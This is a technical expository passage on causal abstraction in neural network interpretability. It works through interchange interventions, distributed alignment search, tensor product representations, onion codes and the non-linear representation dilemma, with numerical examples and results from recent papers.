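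The framework covers both constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, and strong abstraction, which doesn't require separate clusters. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. The paper presents its own constructions as strong abstractions that are not constructive. Category theory makes clear which part of the definition one gives up by dropping the separate clusters, but it doesn't make it easier to decide which groups of units to try in a real network.

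### Where the mapping stops being valid

The equality network implements its algorithm for binary inputs and for activations that those inputs produce. Outside those limits the mapping breaks.

No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, but an experimenter can still set both units to 1. The units are then equal, so the map gives B₁ = 1, but d₁ = 2, as if the members of the first pair were far apart. If the second pair is equal, the sum at the output unit is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs "not alike" while the algorithm outputs "alike". If the second pair is unequal, the sum is 1 − 2.97 = −1.97, so the network outputs "alike" while the algorithm outputs "not alike".

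A map that sets B₁ to 1 only when both units are 0 would repair this, because (1, 1) would then count as unequal and the answers would agree again. But no map works for every activation. With the first pair set to (200, 0), the network's answer is "not alike" whether the second pair is equal or unequal. In the algorithm, changing B₂ always changes the answer, so neither value of B₁ can represent (200, 0).

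The abstraction is valid only if the map assigns no high-level value to such activations. *Abstracting Causal Models* rules this out, since its definition requires a map that covers all the values of a group. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, and they note that constructive abstraction as they define it restricts interventions to activations the network produces on actual inputs. The drawback is that the algorithm then makes no prediction about any other activation, including one that an experimenter might produce by accident.

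Inputs can cause trouble too. Suppose they can be any real numbers and the algorithm compares them for exact equality. If both pairs are unequal and d₂ is the smaller difference, the sum at the output unit is

(d₁ − d₂) − 0.99(d₁ + d₂) = 0.01d₁ − 1.99d₂

This should be 0 or less, but it is above 0 whenever d₂ is less than 1/199 of d₁. On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), both pairs are unequal and the sum is about 0.002, so the network wrongly outputs "not alike". Using 0.999 in place of 0.99 would only lower the limit to 1/1,999. Using 1 would remove the limit, but the network would then output "alike" for every input.

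The algorithm is a valid description of the larger network for the three shapes it has to compare. Each shape has a fixed code, a pair of numbers, and the differences between the codes, as that network measures them, are about 1.30, 1.58 and 1.62, so none is tiny relative to another. Whether the description is valid therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as the weights, and a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies that range.

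### Approximate abstraction

Under an exact definition, a mapping is not an abstraction if it fails on any intervention, whether it fails on one in a million or on half of them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) introduced a graded definition. It uses the distance between the translated low-level result and the high-level result, which an exact abstraction requires to be equal. In the worst-case measure, an abstraction is approximate to degree α if this distance is at most α for every permitted low-level intervention.

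Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a more flexible definition that also allows averages. With it, a researcher chooses a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results, such as the mean. Interchange intervention accuracy, a common score for trained networks, is an average of this kind.

In an example adapted from one of theirs, the average error is less than half the worst-case error. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model rounds each down to a multiple of 10 before adding them. For 17 + 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level sum is 10 + 20 = 30, so the error is 10. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, this happens in 45 cases out of 100, so the average error is 4.5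 and the worst-case error is 10.

The gap between average and worst-case error is wider for the equality network. Suppose four real inputs are chosen at random between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The network is wrong when one difference is less than 1/199 of the other, which happens about 0.67% of the time, so the average error is about 0.0067. The worst-case error is 1, and someone who wanted to make the network fail could do so every time by choosing such inputs.

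The average error is also less impressive than it looks, because two random real numbers are almost never equal. The right answer is therefore almost always "alike", and a network that always gave that answer would do better than the equality network. If each pair is equal half the time, the equality network's error rate falls to about 0.17%, while one that always answers "alike" is wrong half the time. An average error therefore means little without the input distribution and the score of a simple baseline.

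The worst-case measure doesn't depend on how often each intervention occurs, but a single unusual intervention can determine its value. Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the choice of measure depend on the purpose, and suggest that safety might require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input but not on others. This seems sensible, but it means two researchers can measure the same mapping correctly and reach different conclusions about it.

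## Variables spread over many units

Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own group of units. A trained network may instead spread several variables over the same units, as in the earlier example of two units that hold p + q and p − q. To intervene on one of these variables, a researcher must first separate it from the others. In the 1980s Paul Smolensky worked out how a network could spread whole symbolic structures over its units in this way. Critics asked whether parts that overlap so completely could cause anything.

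### Symbolic structures as vectors

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Smolensky proposed that a mental state is a vector of activations and that the exact laws of cognition are the equations that update them. He held that symbols and rules describe cognition at a higher level, and only approximately. He compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics.

A vector for "John loves Mary" can't simply be the sum of a vector for John and a vector for Mary, because "Mary loves John" would have the same sum. Smolensky's solution is the *tensor product*, which binds each *filler*, such as John, to a *role*, such as the lover. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Suppose that John is [2, 1], Mary is [1, 3], the lover role is [1, 1] and the loved role is [1, −1]. Each binding then needs four units:

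| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| John as loved | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

To find the lover in [3, 1, 4, −2], we multiply each pair of units by the lover role, add, and divide by 2. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John. The loved role gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Mary.

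The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the loved role were [1, −0.8], the same procedure would return [2.1, 1.3] for the lover, which is John with a little of Mary mixed in. If a structure has more roles than a role vector has numbers, some overlap is unavoidable, so a rule such as "find the lover" would be only approximately true of the network.

### Whether overlapping parts can cause anything

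Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged connectionists to explain *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts are like sentences, systematicity is easy to explain, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists dismissed the regularity as spurious, while Smolensky tried to meet the challenge with models that were supposed to be non-classical.

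Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first printed in 1990) rejected his solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has to write "John", so the word is there to affect whatever reads the sentence. But when the four units hold [3, 1, 4, −2], the pattern for John as lover, [2, 2, 1, 1], occurs nowhere in the network. They argued that a constituent that isn't there can't cause anything, so it can't explain how the network processes the sentence. They also objected that tensor products would allow systematicity without making it necessary, because someone could just as well build a network that handles one of the two sentences and not the other.

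Smolensky replied that the activations of individual units cause the network's behavior, but constituents explain why those activations have the effects they do. In the table above, flipping the signs of units 2 and 4 turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and a network could do this without computing a separate vector for John or Mary. The same two sign changes exchange the lover and the loved for any pair of fillers. We can check each case from the activations alone, but to see why it works for every pair, we need to know that the vector is a sum of bindings and that the sign changes turn each role into the other.

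The two sides did not reach agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a connectionist model met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but argues that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure analysed NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and concluded that such models still depend completely on a symbolic description.

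Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If a cause is something an experimenter could change to get a different result, then a constituent is a cause when replacing it changes the output in the way the symbolic description predicts. Fodor and McLaughlin could object that the experimenter only ever changes units, but nobody can change the number in a processor's register without changing voltages either.

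### Replacing constituents in trained networks

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to encode a sequence of digits as one vector and then reproduce the sequence from it. They approximated each vector as a sum of bindings between fillers (the digits) and roles, then passed the approximations to the network's own decoder. With suitable roles, such as positions counted from the left or the right, the network still produced the correct digits almost every time. The results were weaker for networks trained on sentences, where an unordered collection of words approximated the vectors nearly as well.

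Soulos and colleagues (2020) used a method that learns the roles instead of having the researcher specify them. Their network translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They subtracted the fitted binding for one word from a hidden vector and added the binding for another word in the same role, and the output usually changed as if the command had contained the new word. A survey of intervention methods by the Stanford AI Lab treats this as a special kind of intervention, in which the new value of a hidden vector is a tensor product representation.

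These experiments require the researcher to describe the whole vector as a sum of bindings. But researchers often have a hypothesis about only one or two variables and don't know what else the vector encodes.

### Rotating before swapping

Suppose two units store two variables, s and t, each of which is 1 or −1. The first unit holds (s + t)/√2 and the second holds (s − t)/√2, which gives four possible states:

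| s | t | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

We want to change s from 1 to −1 with an interchange intervention. The base has (s, t) = (1, 1), and the source has (−1, 1). If we copy unit 1 from the source, the two units become (0, 0), which is not in the table and encodes neither value of either variable. If we copy unit 2 instead, they become (1.41, −1.41), which is not in the table either. Copying both units works here only because the base and source have the same t. In general, it would replace t as well.

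The solution is to change coordinates first. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives s, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives t. We can then replace s with its value from the source run, leave t alone, and convert back. For example, if the base run has s = 1 and t = 1 and the source run has s = −1 and t = −1, the result has s = −1 and t = 1, so the units are set to (0, −1.41). This is the correct state for those values, although neither run produced it.

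The conversion is an *orthogonal* matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. Researchers usually call it a rotation, although it may include a reflection, as it does here. If P keeps the coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the rest to 0, an interchange intervention on that variable replaces the base activations h_b with

R⁻¹((I − P)R h_b + P R h_s)

where h_s are the source activations and I is the identity matrix. The conversion need not be a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method for any invertible alignment map, with one subspace for each variable and an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The subspaces take over the job of the separate physical regions that Chalmers required for the components of an automaton.

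### Distributed alignment search

In the example we knew how the units encoded s and t, but for a trained network someone has to find the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it by gradient descent, the method that trains networks themselves:

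1. Choose an algorithm that solves the task and the intermediate variables to look for.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The remaining coordinates always keep their base values.
3. Pair base inputs with source inputs, and run the algorithm with the chosen variable taken from the source. The result is the output that the network should give.
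4. Run the network on the same inputs, rotate its activations, swap the coordinates assigned to the variable, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The weights of the network and the algorithm stay fixed.
6. Test the finished rotation on new pairs.

For step 3, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of an algorithm that adds the first two of three numbers, then adds the third. With base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), the first sum changes from 4 to 9, so the right output is 9 + 5 = 14. Neither input gives 14 by itself, so the network can't produce the right output by repeating its usual output for either one.

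The alternative to learning a rotation is to test groups of units one at a time. A layer of 32 units has about 600 million groups of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

### What a score has to beat

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the number of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, divided by the number of interventions tried. A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows how misleading the raw score can be. It computes "x₁ and x₂" for binary inputs, with hidden units that are the inputs turned by 20 degrees:

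h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose we treat h₁ as the first argument. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". This is the only one of the 16 combinations of base and source that fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%.

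This score is less impressive than it sounds because the algorithm's answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 cases. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, as would an intervention that left the network unchanged. An IIA therefore needs a chance level for comparison, as the equality network's average error did.

Turning the hidden units back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs and raises the IIA to 100%. The output depends only on which side of 1.8 the sum falls, so any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees also gives an IIA of 100%, and a perfect score leaves some doubt about the exact direction.

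A second baseline is needed because the search is so flexible. A rotation of 4,096 activations has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and training might find a direction that happens to control the output even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran DAS on untrained networks with 16 input numbers. It could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small, but IIA rose when they were orders of magnitude larger than the input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in large layers means that a high score in a very wide layer is weaker evidence than the same score in a narrow one.

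### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, where the answer is "true" if two pairs are both equal or both unequal. Unlike the hand-built network for this task, theirs learned its weights from 1.92 million examples, with a random vector for each object. It answered every test example correctly. They compared DAS with a search through groups of neighbouring units, and with the assignment of single units that was closest to the learned rotation. The best IIAs in the first hidden layer were:

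| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Search over groups of units | Closest single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of each pair | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Equality of the first pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

All three algorithms solve the task, and chance is about 0.50. The first row is the strongest evidence for distributed encoding, because an experimenter who tested only groups of units would have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly after a rotation. The scores are slightly inflated, since they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. In the second layer, the best score for the two equalities falls to 0.67, perhaps because the network has already begun to combine them.

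Even with a perfect score, the coordinates for "the first pair is equal" might encode the two objects themselves, with later layers comparing them. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping the first rotation fixed and training a second one inside the subspace to look for the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at about 0.50, which suggests that the network had already computed the equality and discarded the objects.

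The same test gave the opposite result for a language task. BERT, an early transformer, was used to predict whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but negation reverses the relation. "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found both variables in the ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation recovered word identity within the entailment subspace with an IIA of up to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words rather than an encoding of the relation between them.

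### A price test in a language model

In DAS, the experimenter must fix the size of each subspace in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries between subspaces along with the rotation. Each coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it is swapped. During training, the weights gradually move toward 0 or 1, until each coordinate is swapped either entirely or not at all.

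They applied it to Alpaca, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
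| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For the second algorithm, suppose the base has limits of $2 and $7 and a price of $8, and the source has limits of $3 and $6 and a price of $4. The base answer is "no" because its price is above the upper limit. Replacing the base's value for "below the upper limit" with the source's should change the answer to "yes". The midpoint algorithm makes different predictions, and Alpaca matched them only a little more often than the baseline.

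The first score is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which is possible because an intervention can put the model in a state where it answers better. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-limit algorithm still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same mechanism for these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

Tests on new prompts matter more than the top scores, because the table gives the best result over many layers and positions. A rotation trained with one pair of limits scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a different one. The best score fell only to 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when "True" and "False" replaced "yes" and "no". An untrained model of the same design reached 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero in all of these further tests.

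Wu and colleagues say that a failed search doesn't prove that a network lacks a variable. The variable might have a highly nonlinear encoding, or nobody may have thought to test the right algorithm. A successful search doesn't always single out one algorithm either, since the first two algorithms both describe Alpaca well and the first just leaves out one of the comparisons.

### Newer comparisons

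*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding a chosen variable in several language models. DAS did best, which the paper calls unsurprising because only DAS learned its features from the high-level algorithm. A simpler method that learns which ordinary units to swap, without any rotation, was a strong second. Applying that method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions from activations alone, gave no improvement over ordinary units. No method gave more than weak evidence for a variable that records the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

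Some later methods have challenged DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components substantially improved results on the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own local directions, and learns them without a high-level algorithm. One benchmark task is to change a single attribute of an entity, such as its continent, without affecting others, such as its language. The region-based method did better than DAS on continents, and on Llama-3.1-8B it came within two points of DAS on the other attributes. DAS's global rotation is therefore no longer clearly the best tool, even for this task, which suits it.

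An average IIA can hide that an algorithm describes some inputs perfectly and others badly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) keeps the rotation, using DAS to find an alignment, and then links two inputs if swapping the variable between them works in both directions. The algorithm describes closely linked groups of inputs well, and the other inputs need a different algorithm.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only the algorithm's output after an intervention, not its internal steps. Their method therefore requires less from the researcher. For example, when the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the option labels in each prompt and adds a rule that the base should take its position from the source. If the source's answer is its fourth option, the base should answer with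 its own fourth label. The training targets come from the network's own probabilities, so the method needs neither correct answers nor an algorithm for finding them.

They report that this performs about as well as supervised alignment on the *MIB* tasks with the same amount of data and training. If a method can reach the same score without being given an algorithm, the score alone can't be evidence for an algorithm's details. It supports the narrower claim that a certain subspace controls the output in a certain way. An algorithm with several variables makes more predictions, so a high score across all of them is better evidence for it.

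### Evidence for linear encoding

A rotation can separate variables only if each has its own linear subspace. The linear representation hypothesis suggests that networks generally meet this condition. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly.

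There are good reasons to expect some linear encoding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of operations that can manipulate directions with little distortion. Researchers have also found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and have changed a model's behaviour by intervening on them. Limited space does not rule out linear encoding, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers must also read the features linearly.

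Whether an encoding looks linear can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe work on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white piece was right only 62–75% of the time. A linear readout from the same network of whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right 99% of the time, because the network encoded ownership rather than colour.

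Other features don't fit a single direction. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. A circle is less of a problem for DAS than for the strong hypothesis, because DAS can assign two coordinates to the day and swap them together. Some relations aren't linear either. In some models, a linear map takes a country to its capital but none takes a company to its chief executive, although the models have learned both relations. The linear relations tend to occur often in the training data.

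*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Lee and colleagues think no counterexample can refute the weak version, because it is only a claim about "some" features. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and specify whether the feature can be read out linearly or whether the network uses it to produce its output. The regression that recovered belief states from transformers tested only linear readout, while DAS tests whether the network uses the feature.

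The main theoretical arguments for linearity apply to a network's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear encoding in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this discrepancy as an open problem.

### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that no rotation can separate. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The obvious hypothesis was that the network's state has a separate subspace for each position in the sequence.

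The smallest networks instead used the length of a symbol's vector to record its position. The decimal 3.72 is a rough analogy, since it stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in a single number, each at a tenth of the previous scale. A symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, but it gets shorter at later positions. The longest vector determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the corresponding vector, which leaves the second symbol's vector as the longest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Any subspace that contains the first symbol also contains the others at smaller scales, so swapping the subspace's contents changes all of them.

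To change one symbol, they subtracted its vector and added the vector for the new symbol, both at the scale for that position. They learned the vectors and scales from data, and compared this intervention with two linear ones:

| What the intervention assumes | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
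| An onion code | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With 64 units, only the onion intervention works. This may be because the network is too small to have a separate direction for each symbol in each position, which would require nearly 300 directions. DAS doesn't seem to be the reason the linear interventions fail, since it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input.

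In the last column, the onion intervention scores 0.94 on networks with 1,024 units, even though those networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales can imitate the way these larger networks store symbols. A high score for one kind of encoding therefore doesn't show that the network uses only that encoding.

It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. The experiments used one kind of recurrent network on a simple task, and an onion code gives access to its contents only in a fixed order. But a language model has to fit many features into a relatively small vector, which could create the same pressure to compress.

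A nonlinear alignment map could separate the layers of an onion representation, and Csordás and colleagues describe one that is approximately invertible. But Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, because they consider a successful alignment weaker evidence when the map can be nonlinear.

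## What follows if any mapping is allowed

An alignment map need not be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any invertible map, then, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. If that is right, finding such a map gives no evidence for one of these algorithms over another.

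### The theorem and its scope

The five assumptions are:

1. The inputs are *countable*, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Every layer is *injective*: two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
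4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a coordinate to itself, in an order that matches the order of calculation, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The algorithm must also solve the same task as the network. The theorem therefore implies that a network that adds numbers implements every addition algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions, but not that it also plays chess. Putnam made a similar claim about automata with inputs and outputs, but this theorem covers algorithms with separate variables and interventions on each one.

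The theorem is also limited to interchange interventions, although their values may come from runs that include earlier interchange interventions. Researchers usually use only this kind.

### A map that does the calculation

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes "a and b", and its last hidden layer has two units. The first unit holds the answer, and the second holds a number from 1 to 4 that identifies the input. The rest of the network ignores the second unit and outputs "true" if the first is above 0.5.

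We want to show that this layer implements an algorithm that copies a into a variable v and then computes "v and b". This looks hopeless, because the network has finished its calculation by this layer. But we can choose an alignment map that gives each state new coordinates:

| Input (a, b) | Activations | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
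| (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |

We assign the first new coordinate to v and leave the second unassigned. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first one determines v, which is 0 if that coordinate is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm now has v = 1 and b = 1 and outputs "true", so we let (3, 2) stand for the activations (1, 32). The 1 makes the network output "true", and the 32 keeps this entry distinct from the others. For base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), the swap gives (2, 4) and the algorithm outputs "false", so we choose (0, 24). Once we have chosen activations for all twelve such pairs, IIA is 100%.

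This alignment map is a lookup table. As with the black-box abstraction, we worked out the algorithm's answers and wrote them into the map, and the network computed only the step from its first unit to the output. No rotation could reproduce those answers, because for these inputs, swapping along a single direction changes the first unit in proportion to the difference between the source's number and the base's. If that change is enough to give "true" for base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), where the difference is 1, it also gives "true" for base (0, 0) and the same source, where the difference is 2 and the algorithm's answer is "false".

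The general proof builds a map of this kind for each layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables:

1. List the states that the layer can be in before anyone intervenes on it. Because the inputs are countable, so is this list.
2. Give each state new coordinates, so that no two states share a value on any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the input and any earlier interventions, which is enough to work out the variable assigned to it.
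3. An intervention combines coordinates from different runs. For each combination that isn't already a state on the list, choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always unused activations to choose from, because if one setting gives an answer without a tie, all settings close enough to it give the same answer. That makes uncountably many settings, and the list has used only countably many.
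4. Extend the map to all remaining activations in a way that keeps it invertible.

Step 2 depends on injectivity. No map could match the hand-built equality network to a rival algorithm, because the network gave identical hidden activations to two inputs that the algorithm had to tell apart. If the network had kept any trace of the difference, an unrestricted map could have used it. Chalmers thought that the components of a realistic system could not each hold a record of all the others. But in the proof, one coordinate can hold such a record because a real number has unlimited digits.

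### Whether transformers keep their inputs apart

Although ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, provided that one compares the activations at all positions in a layer. They conjectured that the vector at the last position alone is enough.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for transformers with smooth activation functions, and extended it to trained models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a *real-analytic* function of the model's weights, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, since one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random weights therefore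 have probability zero of giving both prompts the same last vector. A step of gradient descent almost never flattens a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none, so the result still holds after any finite number of steps. Someone could still make two prompts share a last vector on purpose, for example by giving two words the same initial vector.

They also looked for merged prompts in six language models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.001 apart, well above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Storing the weights at lower precision produced no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same for models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

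The proof assumes real numbers, but computers can represent only finitely many. The last vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors, which is fewer than the number of possible 3,900-token prompts with a vocabulary of about 128,000. Some long prompts must therefore share a vector, although nobody is likely to find a pair by sampling. This matters less for the theorem about algorithms, which only requires different prompts to produce different activations across all positions taken together.

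Nikolaou and colleagues think injectivity provides a sound basis for interpretability, because a method's failure to find something can't be due to missing information. But injectivity also makes a method's success weaker evidence about what the network computes. If the activations always determine the whole input, they also determine everything that could be calculated from it, whether or not the network ever calculates it.

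### Finding such maps in practice

A map can exist without anyone being able to learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment that introduced DAS. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of examples correctly. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- the identity map, which keeps the original units and searches for the best group of them
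- an orthogonal map, as in the original experiment
- a reversible network, which splits the activations into two parts and repeatedly adds to each part a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in the opposite order undoes this, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

With orthogonal maps, the equality of each pair was easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third, as in the original study. With reversible networks, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps might conclude that the variables are in the early layers, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map.

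They also tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the first layer, where chance is about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparisons afterwards, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network was injective. They found no merged inputs in samples of 1,280,000, so a failure of injectivity was unlikely. But the network preserved the identity of the objects only in very small differences. In the third layer, the closest inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for the closest inputs that differed in one of the two equalities.

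The size of the training set also mattered. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training examples when it was trained on 1,000 interventions, but couldn't get above 55% on them when it was trained on 1,280,000. This suggests the map could memorise a short lookup table but was too small for a long one. A low score can therefore reflect a limit of the map rather than a fact about the network being studied.

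### Networks that cannot do the task

Another experiment used *indirect object identification*, in which a text names two people and the model must complete a sentence about one giving something to the other. After "Anna and Tom found a ring. Tom gave it to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

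Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Of the four sizes they used, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as alignment maps, all four had perfect IIA when their weights were still random. After full training, IIA was lower for the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations had become harder to separate.

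These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An abstraction must also match the network's output when nobody intervenes. These models get the task wrong, so strictly speaking the algorithm is not an abstraction of them under any map.

The lookup table shows how IIA can be high anyway. Suppose we damage the small network so that the input (1, 1) produces the activations (0, 4). The network now answers "false" to every input. But the twelve entries we filled in still work, and of the four cases with the same base and source, only (1, 1) gives the wrong answer, so the IIA is 15/16. With 1,000 inputs, base and source would match in one case in 1,000, so a network that was wrong on every input could score 99.9%. An IIA therefore means little unless the network's ordinary accuracy is reported with it.

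The learned maps probably do something less crude than this, since they also worked on test sentences outside their training data. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so the maps had learned something that applied to new sentences about familiar names, not a general rule about who gives what to whom.

### Vacuous, or a means of control

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without an assumption about how networks encode information. This leads to what they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables with nonlinear encodings, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for.

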